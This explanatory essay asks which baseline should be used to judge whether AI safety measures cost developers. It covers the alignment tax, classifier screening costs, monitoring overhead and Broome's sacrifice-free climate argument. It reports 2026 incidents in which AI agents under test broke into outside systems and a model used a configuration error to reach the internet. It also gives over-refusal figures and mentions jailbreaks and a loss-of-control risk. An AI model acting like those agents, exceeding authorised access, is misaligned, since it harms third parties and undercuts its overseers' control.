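# Baselines for judging whether safety measures are costs to AI developers

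## What does it mean to say that a safety measure costs a developer something?

AI developers are the companies that build and sell large artificial-intelligence systems. A safety measure is any step such a company takes to make harm from its systems less likely, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, limiting who may use it, guarding it against theft, or holding back a training run until better safeguards are in place. To say that a measure costs the developer something is to compare the developer's situation with the measure to its situation under some alternative. The same measure may be a heavy loss compared with one alternative and no loss compared with another. People can assume that a measure has a cost, and argue about whether that cost is worth bearing, without saying which alternative they have in mind.

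### The basic terms

A **baseline** is the situation one compares an outcome with to decide whether someone has gained or lost. Suppose a commuter takes the train on a snowy morning and reaches work at nine. On an ordinary day she drives and arrives at half past eight. If she had driven through the snow, she would have arrived at ten. Whether the train made her half an hour late or saved her an hour depends on which of these drives is the baseline, not on anything about the train.

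A **cost** is any respect in which someone ends up worse off than in the stated baseline. If the baseline is the drive through the snow, and the commuter's fare is more than she would have spent on petrol, the difference is a cost to her, even though the hour she saves may be worth far more. So something can have a cost and still leave a person better off overall.

A **sacrifice** is a narrower idea, a net loss that someone bears for the sake of others, again relative to a stated baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He acts purely for another person's sake but sacrifices nothing, because he would have missed the play anyway. Giving up the ticket would have been a sacrifice if he had been well. The entry also describes a driver with plenty of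 time who slows down because children are playing nearby. Her caution is a safety measure that costs her almost nothing, but it would be costly if she were late.

A simple test for sacrifice is whether the person ends up in a situation she likes less than the original one. Because the test depends on her preferences, its result can differ from the company accounts. For example, a founder who cares a good deal about safety may prefer a cautious year with lower profits to a reckless one with higher profits.

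Safety measures matter to outsiders because AI systems can hurt people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call this an **externality**, an effect on others for which the person causing it neither pays nor is paid. A man who keeps his neighbour awake by playing the drums at midnight imposes an externality on her. Suppose she buys him an electronic kit with headphones. He likes it as much as the old drums, and she would rather have the sleep than the money. The switch is a **Pareto improvement**, meaning that at least one person prefers the new situation and no one prefers the old one. Economists generally expect an externality to leave room for some change of this kind, so it is at least possible to end a harm without making anyone worse off.

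### Three baselines

There are at least three baselines for judging whether a safety measure has cost an AI developer something, and it is easy to switch between them by mistake. The present-position baseline is the developer's current earnings and lead, assuming they continue unchanged. The business-as-usual baseline is what the developer could expect if it did not adopt the measure and everyone carried on as forecast. The adequate-conditions baseline is the position the developer would have in conditions that meet a stated standard of adequacy.

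The present position is the easiest of these baselines to observe, because it can be read from last year's accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a measure does. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, the philosopher Daniel Immerman describes a patient whose disease makes him feel steadily worse. Treatment slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A before-and-after comparison makes the treatment look harmful because it combines the effects of the disease with those of the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Immerman is writing about what it is to harm someone, not about firms' expenses, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. If a developer's lead was already shrinking, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to its safety team.

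Government economists work with the same distinction. In its guidelines for assessing new rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2024), defines the baseline as the best estimate of how the world would develop without the rule, and adds that this is different from assuming no change in current conditions. It calls such a forecast "business as usual". If an industry is in steep decline or moving overseas, a new rule is likely to cost it less than it would cost a stable or growing industry. The forecast also takes in other rules that are certain to arrive, for instance through a court order or a state law, so a firm cannot blame a federal rule for an expense that a state was about to impose on it. (The text dates from December 2024 and cites a White House circular that the Trump administration rescinded the next month, as *Guidance Is Not Enough* records, so federal practice may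 have moved since.)

The choice of baseline can change an estimate by trillions of dollars. In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a tax bill, and the tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire. The current-law baseline assumed that taxes would rise the next year, while the current-policy baseline assumed that the cuts would continue (Washington Examiner, *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*, 2025). *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Swagel, 2025), by the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, covered the tax part of the bill. It would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034 on the current-law baseline, but reduce them by $0.3 trillion on the baseline adjusted for current policy. Republicans, whose bill it was, had asked for a current-policy estimate (Bloomberg Government, *Tax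 Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*, 2025). The current-policy baseline resembles the present-position baseline. The current-law baseline is closer to business as usual, although statute fixes its assumptions and a forecaster might choose others.

Business as usual is also a difficult baseline to use, because nobody can observe it and, for an AI developer, it rests on guesses about rivals, customers and governments. When no single forecast is easy to defend, EPA allows analysts to use several. It gives the example of the 2019 repeal of a 2015 rule on which waters have federal protection. Nobody knew how far states would voluntarily keep to the old standard, so the analysts estimated the effects under more than one assumption.

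What would otherwise have happened may also be bad in itself. Immerman discusses a case from the literature in which a man in a rage chokes someone, but would have dismembered him without anger-management training. Compared with what would have happened, the choking is no harm at all, which is absurd, and Immerman concludes that a baseline ought to be neutral. A developer's forecast profits can raise a similar problem if part of them comes from risks that other people bear without payment. Giving up that part is a loss relative to the forecast, but it is less obvious that it should count as a loss for every purpose. This is the main attraction of comparing the developer with adequate conditions instead.

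"Adequate" can refer to a matter of fact, such as a level of risk, or to what firms owe to others. A baseline that depends on what people are entitled to or ought to do is a moralised baseline. The EPA does something partly similar when it estimates the costs of a new rule, because its baseline usually assumes that firms fully comply with existing rules, even where they do not. If a factory never installed a filter that the law already requires, the filter does not count as a cost of the new rule. But this baseline assumes only compliance with existing law, which may fall well short of adequate safety.

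The closest idea in the philosophy of harm compares what someone did with the "moral minimum", meaning what he would have done by meeting his obligations and going no further. Immerman rejects this account with a counterexample. A parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and the rock injures the dog's shoulder. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so he did only the moral minimum, and the account implies that he did not harm the dog. On Immerman's view, harm and obligation are independent. If loss and obligation are independent too, a precaution can still be a cost to a developer that has a duty to pay for it.

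### An invented example

A hypothetical developer would expect a profit of 100 if its present position continued. But its rivals are catching up, so its business-as-usual forecast is 80. If every firm in the industry met an adequate safety standard, the developer would make 60.

The developer is considering four measures. Measure A is efficiency-neutral, meaning that it doesn't change the developer's speed, performance or expenses, so profit stays at 80. Measure B is a set of partial precautions that the developer takes alone. Some customers leave for faster rivals, and profit drops to 65. Measure C is the same set of precautions, taken by all firms. No firm gets ahead by skipping them, customers trust the industry a little more, and the developer's profit rises to 85. Under measure D, all firms meet the full standard, and the developer's profit falls to 60.

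| Measure | Profit | Compared with present position (100) | Compared with business as usual (80) | Compared with adequate conditions (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: efficiency-neutral | 80 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| B: partial precautions, alone | 65 | −35 | −15 | +5 |
| C: partial precautions, all firms | 85 | −15 | +5 | +25 |
| D: full standard, all firms | 60 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

Each measure is the same in every column. Measure B, for example, involves the same precautions and expense whether it appears as a loss of 35 or a gain of 5.

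Measure A shows how using the present position as a baseline misleads. After the developer adopts the measure, its profit falls from 100 to 80. Rivals cause the whole fall, which would have happened without the measure, but a manager who looks only at the two years' accounts concludes that safety reduced profit by a fifth.

Two of the zeros in the table are true by definition. Measure A scores zero against business as usual because that is what "efficiency-neutral" means, and measure D scores zero against adequate conditions because it puts the adequate standard into force. Neither zero is evidence that such measures exist in practice. All four measures are also *no-worse-than-adequate*, meaning that each leaves the developer at least as well off as it would be in adequate conditions, even though B and D leave it worse off than under business as usual.

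Changing the baseline shifts every row by the same amount, so the measures rank the same in every column, with C the most profitable, followed by A, B and D. A developer that only wants to know which measure is most profitable can therefore ignore the baseline. The baseline matters when calling a measure a gain or a loss, and when comparing figures from different columns. For example, measure B's +5 against adequate conditions looks better than measure C's −15 against the present position, but C brings in 20 more than B. EPA warns its analysts against combining results from different baselines and asks them to measure every option against the same one.

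Does one of the columns give the real cost? Philosophers disagree about the parallel question for harm. Alastair Norcross thinks the facts support only comparative statements, such as that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would and better off than another. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account, on which an act can be said to harm someone without naming an alternative. The most widely held accounts compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a new paper by Adam Wingårdh, describes them as dominant, though Wingårdh argues against them. Immerman prefers a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person at all. For a regulator and a developer, that would mean comparing the rule with no rule, even if the regulator's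 actual alternative was a harsher rule. For practical purposes the dispute doesn't need to be settled, provided that anyone who puts a figure on a measure's cost names the baseline.

### Whose loss, and of what

"The developer" is also ambiguous. It may mean the firm, its investors or its staff, and the same measure can affect them differently. A six-month product delay might cost the firm half a year of sales, badly hurt an investor who has to sell that year, barely affect one who plans to hold the shares for a decade, and come as a relief to the engineers. EPA treats this as a question of standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. It admits that standing can be hard to decide, as with a multinational that has plants in the United States and shareholders elsewhere. It also asks that if a group's costs are counted, its benefits be counted too. By that rule, anyone who reports what a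 delay costs a developer's investors should also report what those investors save if the delay prevents an expensive accident.

A developer can lose more than money to a safety measure. Testing takes time and compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train and run its models and could have used to improve the next one. A firm that releases later than its rivals may also lose market position, and with it customers or recruits who want to work for the leader. The single profit figure in the table assumes that somebody has already converted these losses into money, but they do not convert neatly into one another. For example, a firm with plenty of cash and too few chips might prefer a test with a much larger wage bill to one that ties up its computers for two weeks.

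Whether a safety measure is a net cost can also depend on the period over which it is assessed. A precaution may cost money at the start and pay off only years later, if at all. EPA cautions that an analyst who treats one period as typical of the rest can misjudge the size of the net benefit, and possibly even its sign. A measure that loses a developer three months of sales but averts a scandal three years later could be a net loss in this year's accounts and a net gain over five years.

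### Why the label matters

People who call a measure costly usually want to draw a conclusion from it. A developer may claim compensation, and for measure B it could ask for 35, 15 or nothing, depending on the column. It may also use the cost as an excuse for doing nothing. A firm that declines measure D can cite a loss of 40, while a critic would say the measure only brings its earnings down to what they should have been all along.

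Developers also receive praise for adopting measures that are labeled costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak sense of altruism, in which concern for others is at least part of the motive, from a strong sense, in which the agent also believes that she will lose by acting. Managers who expected the profit of 100 to continue could be altruistic in the strong sense if they adopted measure A out of concern for the public and believed that they were giving up 20, even if they were actually giving up nothing.

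Finally, analysts use costs to predict what firms will do. The EPA tells its economists to assume that firms maximise profit unless there is evidence that they behave otherwise. A profit-maximising firm rejects measure B because adopting it would leave the firm 15 worse off than carrying on as before. The firm would still be 5 better off than in an adequately safe industry, but that gives it no reason to adopt the measure.

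## Which safety measures cost nothing compared with business as usual?

A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to reject an efficiency-neutral safety measure, meaning one that leaves it as well off as it would otherwise have been. If such measures exist, they should be the easiest to get adopted. But checking a claim that a measure is neutral requires knowing which resource and what period the claim covers.

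If a developer puts a filter in front of its model to block dangerous questions, the model reasons as well as before, but the filter uses chips that could have served customers. Training the model to refuse such questions instead may require no extra chips afterwards, but it may make the model worse at mathematics. A measure is fully efficiency-neutral only if it is neutral in every resource the developer cares about. A measure that costs more in compute but saves the same amount in wages breaks even, but it would lose money if chip prices rose.

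Whether a safety measure costs the developer anything can depend on the period considered. If a measure delays a release by two weeks, the developer loses two weeks of sales that quarter. Whether the delay still matters three years later depends on whether the developer catches up or every later release also slips by two weeks.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

People who design safeguards often think of safety as trading off against usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness to make its AI safer. Usefulness can be defined as effective serial speed, which is the developer's rate of progress relative to what it would be if the developer ignored the danger from its own AI's actions. By this definition, an efficiency-neutral measure causes no slowdown,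 while another measure might set the developer back as much as slowing all its staff and computers by 20%.

In this model, a developer can get more safety by using better techniques, which give more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or by increasing its safety budget, which means accepting a greater loss. Suppose a monitoring system slows a developer by 10% and catches 60 of every 100 dangerous actions by its AI. Engineers could improve the technique so that it catches 80 with the same slowdown, or the developer could increase its budget and run the old system more intensively, catching 75 with a 20% slowdown. Engineers might also find a way to catch the same 60 with a slowdown of 1%, which would make the measure nearly neutral.

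In the model, a developer adopts the cheapest safety measures first, so it would already have adopted every free measure it knew about. If a supposedly free measure has been available for years and a developer still doesn't use it, either the measure isn't free or the developer doesn't behave as modeled.

Redwood Research thinks that both kinds of developer will exist. The model fits a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, for example because a competitor is a year behind. It also fits a developer whose staff can bargain for changes up to some total cost and choose the changes themselves. It fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer looks for the cheapest way to satisfy those people, which may not be the cheapest way to make its AI safer. Outside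 assessors, for instance, have to concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. A measure's cost still helps to predict whether a company will adopt it in these cases, but it may matter less than how easy the measure is to explain or verify. A developer may ignore a free measure that nobody demands and pay for an expensive one that impresses a regulator.

### What safety training does to a model

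The loss of performance that comes with safety training is known as the alignment tax. An early reference point is a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Lin and colleagues later made the first comprehensive study of the tax, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that this kind of training could worsen translation, reading comprehension and answers to general questions.

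More recent measurements concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested such models' reasoning before and after training them on examples of safe behaviour. Training on a set of examples called DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 15.16 points for one model and 14.64 for another. Training on a different set, SafeChain, harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety, so there appears to be a steep trade-off between safety and reasoning.

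*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss of reasoning ability from safety training. It proposes that much of the loss comes from the style of the training examples, which are usually written by another model or a human and differ from what the model being trained would write. The researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% better than after ordinary safety training on R1-ACT, with safety maintained. The loss of reasoning ability also tended to be larger when the mismatch in style was larger.

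These improvements are measured against ordinary safety training, so they don't show that the tax has fallen to zero. Showing that requires a comparison with the model before any safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in the model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. According to the 2025 survey, existing remedies still left a slight loss.

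Even this test doesn't quite measure a cost against business as usual, because the developer might never have sold the original model. If the developer normally gives every model some safety training before release, part of the measured tax would have occurred anyway, and only the extra loss from a new method counts as that method's cost. The test also measures only reasoning, so a method could pass it and still need expensive data or a longer training run.

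### The price of screening

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories, to block conversations in which someone seems to be seeking help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

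*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the compute figure by counting how much text the classifiers would have to process in 1,000 random exchanges from real Claude traffic. When Anthropic announced the system, it noted that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But a rise of 0.38 percentage points is only 19 extra refusals in that sample, which could easily be chance. The same rise would mean 38,000 extra refusals over ten million conversations. The sample was too small to detect a rise of this size reliably, so it cannot show that the classifiers are neutral.

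*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation. While a model writes an answer, it computes many internal numbers that it normally uses once and discards. The researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to recognise harmful content. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a short piece of text), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier.

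| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe first, full classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

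The 3.5 in the last row means that the new classifiers need 3.5% of the compute that the earlier ones did, not that they add 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic says they add roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is close to 3.5% of the original 23.7%.

Whether the new system costs Anthropic anything depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it would have kept the earlier classifiers, the change saves compute and improves safety. If it would have used no classifiers, the new system adds about 1% to its compute bill and turns some customers away. The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison the earlier system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third.

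An average over all traffic can also hide a heavy loss for a few customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models screened genetic designs, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless designs and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, although the two refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so it wouldn't have delayed a biologist, but it also didn't identify any of the toxins.

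Monitoring an AI that acts on its own can cost far more than screening a chat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a system that watches models during training and testing. It starts with classifiers that use little compute and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use much more. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (running a model, as opposed to training it), though the figure varied a lot between tasks. The company also monitors customers' use of Astra, its most capable model at the time, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks can sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Engineers can reduce the cost of monitoring, but *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that each saving brings a loss elsewhere. For instance,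 if a classifier that uses little compute decides what a more compute-intensive one will see, the second classifier never sees most of the traffic.

Each of these measured safeguards uses more of at least one resource than business as usual. The newest classifiers add the least, and their 1% overhead is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it.

### Neutrality as an assumption

In economic models, a safety measure can be neutral because the modeller has made it so. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. One of his examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The cost to a firm of each unit it sells is

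cost = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data used for safety training. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much imperfect training adds, and β says how quickly more data helps. If β is one half, for example, quadrupling the data halves the second term. As n rises, the cost can only fall.

Tsoy explicitly assumes in his model that greater safety investment will not make the language model less useful. His reason is that *a* already reflects the best balance between safety and usefulness, including any alignment tax, and that extra data only helps the firm get closer to that balance. This is reasonable for the everyday errors he has in mind (he sets catastrophic risks aside). But his results are not evidence that safety training leaves performance intact, because he assumed it. The investment is also not efficiency-neutral, even inside the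 model, since data and training cost money and the cost grows in proportion to the amount of data.

### When customers bear the loss

A measure can also look free because the loss falls on someone other than the developer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its compute between making its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. In one of the safer policies he considers, the developer puts all of its compute into safety research for the first year. Its compute doubles every six months, so after that year it has four times as much and can do the original capability research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

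Customers lose all of the value they would have received over two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because compute keeps growing and most of the value comes late. If safety research is more productive than this policy allows for, a less strict policy is enough. The developer then spends 7.5 months on safety alone, and afterwards puts 40.1% of its compute into safety and 38.9% into serving customers. Under that policy, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but still about half of the two-year value.

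Gan calculates the value of the services that customers receive, not the developer's profit. If compute is scarce and the developer can charge more for it, the developer may lose less than its customers do, but it may lose more if they leave for a rival. The numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, and Gan states clearly that they are not estimates.

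### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work for safety reasons in 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by no longer running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold as well, and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

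A second stoppage followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal use of the models resumed the same day, and dates the original incident to 2 September. By those dates, the stoppage lasted at most about four weeks.

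Anthropic's pauses were narrower. The company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, after three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. It had paused outside testing of unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to OODA Loop's summary of the post, most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring tools. Gizmodo noted that the post gave no date for resuming the outside tests.

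Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, that researchers who normally work on the first stage of training took on security work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Not all of this is a cost of the July incidents, because the engineers began to move in April (Fortune, 2026). A forecast made at the end of June would already have included their absence from product work.

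OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no sum. Anthropic said its security work took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Pausing may also weaken a company's competitive position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause could put the two companies on different release timelines just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

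The monitoring figure allows a rough guess at one part of the slowdown. If OpenAI's compute is fixed and every unit of research compute needs another 0.2 units for monitoring, 83% of the compute is left for research. Gan assumes, for illustration, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which would make research about 9% slower. If OpenAI bought extra chips instead, research would go as fast as before, but OpenAI would spend more money.

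A developer's revenue can rise during a pause in training even if the pause costs it money. If monthly revenue rises from 100 to 106 during the pause but would have reached 108 without it, the pause has cost 2 that month. The larger loss may come later, because current revenue comes from models the developer has already finished, while the pause delays products that aren't on sale yet. A pause could even raise revenue for a while if the developer uses the idle chips to serve customers.

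### Accidents in the forecast

So far, business as usual has meant that the developer carries on without the measure and has no accidents. A realistic forecast would include accidents, lawsuits and lost trust, each weighted by its likelihood.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 million and prevents an accident that would cost it $80 million. If the chance of the accident is 10%, the expected loss under business as usual is $8 million, so the precaution is a net gain of $3 million. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $0.8 million, and the precaution is a net cost of $4.2 million. Two managers can use the same baseline and agree on the price of the precaution, which accountants can measure, yet disagree about whether it is a net cost because they have to guess the chance of an accident. An analyst who includes the avoided accident in the net figure would count it twice by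 also listing it as a separate benefit.

The Hugging Face incident shows how large the losses left out of a baseline can be. After testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI said it believed that the protections it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If so, applying them to the test would have used some compute and perhaps spoiled part of the experiment, but spared the company much of the disruption that followed, including notifying more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. This is easier to say with hindsight, but a forecast made in June that left out any chance of such an incident would have overstated the precaution's cost.

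Gan's model shows the same effect on a much larger scale. In the model, full speed carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI, but the forecast of services ignores this risk. The slower policy that lowers five-year value to customers by 13% reduces the chance to 8%. If services end with a catastrophe, customers could expect at most about 31% of the full-speed forecast value at full speed and about 80% under the slower policy, so the loss becomes a large gain. Gan reports risk and services separately and doesn't make this calculation.

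A safety measure saves the developer money only to the extent that the developer would have borne the harm it prevents. In Tsoy's main model, the firms that use the language model pay for accidents, while its provider has no liability and suffers no direct loss of reputation. The provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge, which don't fully reward it for the savings it makes possible. A precaution can therefore be a net cost to the provider even when it saves the industry more than it costs. Tsoy finds that, as a result, the provider may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

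## How does Broome argue that a harm can be removed without sacrifice?

If a precaution saves other people more than it costs the firm that takes it, those people could in principle pay the firm to take it and still be better off. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, the philosopher John Broome (2012) makes a similar argument about climate change. He says the inefficiency that greenhouse gas causes can be removed without a sacrifice from anyone, so the delegates who meet every year at United Nations conferences need not divide up a burden that no government will accept. He credits the point to the economist Duncan Foley.

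### Four lessons from economics

In 2018 Broome set out his argument as four lessons. He compares states, each of which is the whole past, present and future of the world. One state dominates another if moving from the second to the first would be a Pareto improvement. A state is efficient if no possible state dominates it, given the resources and technology that people have.

The first lesson is that an economy with an externality is inefficient, apart from rare exceptions. *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?* (Kelleher, 2015) illustrates this with two office workers. Tyler smokes five cigarettes a day at work, and the smoke bothers Brittany. He would give up one cigarette for $4 and she would pay up to $10 for him to do so, so any price in between suits them both. Each further cigarette is harder for him to give up and matters less to her. For the third, he wants $6,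 which is also the most she would pay. For the fourth, he wants $7 and she would pay only $5, so the bargaining stops when Tyler is down to two a day. Five a day was inefficient because both would have accepted a deal to reduce it.

Broome's second lesson is that at least one of the states that dominate the original is itself efficient. His rough argument starts from the original and moves to a state that dominates it, then to one that dominates that, and so on until no more improvements are possible. He admits that this argument isn't rigorous and gives a full proof separately. The lesson means that people can remove all of the inefficiency without making anyone worse off. Some of the harm can remain, as it does for Brittany, who still breathes the smoke of two cigarettes.

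The third lesson is that putting a price on a harm can produce an efficient state that doesn't dominate the original one. Suppose the office charges Tyler $6 per cigarette, instead of leaving Brittany to pay him. He then has no reason to smoke more than two a day. Economists call this internalising the externality, which means making the person who causes a harm pay a price equal to its cost to others. The result is efficient even if the office keeps the money, because the price only has to change Tyler's behaviour. But Tyler liked the original state better, because he now pays $12 a day for something that used to be free and has given up three cigarettes.

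For greenhouse gas, the price could be a carbon tax. Broome (2024), in *Why Not a Carbon Tax?*, notes that the US government has raised its estimate of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide from $51 to $190, which he thinks is probably still too low. He suggests it would be more practical to decide how much more gas the world can emit without too great a risk, and then keep raising the tax until emissions are falling fast enough to stay within that limit.

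The fourth lesson combines the price with payments between people. The office could give Tyler's $12 back to him as a fixed daily sum, but he would still have given up three cigarettes. He would want at most $16 for those, and Brittany would pay up to $24. If she gives him $20, both prefer the result to the original situation, and it is still efficient. Returning Tyler's money isn't enough to compensate him, so the person who benefits has to add something. Broome expects the same to be true of a carbon tax.

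Broome's proof of this last lesson assumes that production and preferences are convex, which rules out large economies of scale, among other things. If the assumption fails, correcting the externality without sacrifice is still possible in principle, but not by this combination of a price and payments. He knows of no particular reason to expect this problem with greenhouse gas.

### Where the baseline comes in

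The third lesson needs no baseline because it is only about efficiency, and testing whether a state is efficient means comparing it with all the other possible states. The second and fourth lessons need a baseline because they are about sacrifice. On Broome's definition, someone makes a sacrifice if she prefers the original state to the one she ends up in, and the original is the state with the externality still in it. In his 2012 lecture he calls this state "business as usual". *Do not ask for morality* shows it on a diagram as the position where nobody does anything about climate change.

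In the baseline, Tyler smokes five cigarettes a day for free, so he makes no sacrifice if he likes the final arrangement at least as much.

Because a state includes the future, business as usual is a forecast, and what people would have under it can differ from what they seem to own today. This matters for the owners of coal, oil and gas, whose reserves would lose value under a carbon tax. In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) say that these owners would need compensation if nobody is to lose, but only for what the reserves are really worth. Financial markets price the reserves as if people will burn all of them. Burning them all would change the climate so severely that it would destroy the economy that pays for the fuel, so the owners could never have earned what the market price implies.

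Suppose an owner's shares trade at 100, but the income she would actually receive from them under business as usual is worth 40, and a carbon tax would reduce that to 10. A payment of 30 would bring her back to 40, so she would sacrifice nothing relative to business as usual, though she would still be 60 worse off than she is now. Broome and Foley regard that 60 as a loss from a bad investment that nobody else has to compensate her for.

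### An example with two generations

Most of the harm from greenhouse gas will fall on people who don't exist yet and cannot strike a bargain as Brittany did. Foley's answer is a simple model, which Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, sets out in order to criticise it. The present generation divides what it produces into three parts:

output = C + K + E

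C is the present generation's own consumption, K is its ordinary investment in things like roads and factories, and E is its investment in cutting emissions. Later people benefit from both K and E. If the present generation raises E and lowers K by the same amount, it can keep C the same.

In this invented example, the present generation produces 100 units, and each unit of ordinary investment is worth 1.6 units to later people. The present generation moves 5 units from ordinary investment to cutting emissions.

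| | Business as usual | After the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present consumption (C) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Ordinary investment (K) | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Investment in cutting emissions (E) | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Later people's benefit from ordinary capital | 32 | 24 | −8 |
| Climate harm to later people | −20 | −5 | +15 |
| Later people's total | 12 | 19 | +7 |

Later people lose 8 in capital and avoid 15 in harm, so they gain 7. The present generation consumes as much as before, but of different things. People may fly less and eat less meat, for example, and have to find other goods they like as much. The generations could also share the gain. If the present generation consumed 2 units more and invested 2 less, later people would lose another 3.2 and still gain 3.8.

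The switch works only because it prevents 15 units of harm to later people, which is more than the 8 units they lose. If it had prevented just 6, they would have ended up 2 worse off. The theory implies that some switch of this kind must be worthwhile, because polluters who pay nothing to pollute carry on until the last bit of pollution is worth almost nothing to them, so they lose little by giving it up. The theory doesn't establish how far the switch can go before it stops being worthwhile.

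### How later people can pay earlier ones

Broome and Foley explain the flow of payment with two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island's factories to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders could pay the Windward Islanders a small fee to pollute less, and both sides would gain. But if the wind is so strong that nothing can travel against it, the fee cannot arrive. The smog is still an externality, but nobody can reduce it without making the Windward Islanders worse off. This is one of the rare exceptions to the first lesson, and it resembles the relation between people alive now and people who will live in two hundred years.

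Now suppose the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts down to Leeward Island. They can reward themselves for cutting the smog by keeping some of the gifts. People alive today also leave gifts for later generations, such as cities, farmland and the natural resources they choose not to use up. They could leave a cleaner atmosphere and a little less of these gifts.

A generation might care only about itself and leave things behind by accident. It would then have no gifts to hold back. Broome and Foley find this implausible, because most people with wealth leave some of it to their heirs when they could have spent it all. They also describe a second way to remove the harm without sacrifice, which works even if the present generation is selfish.

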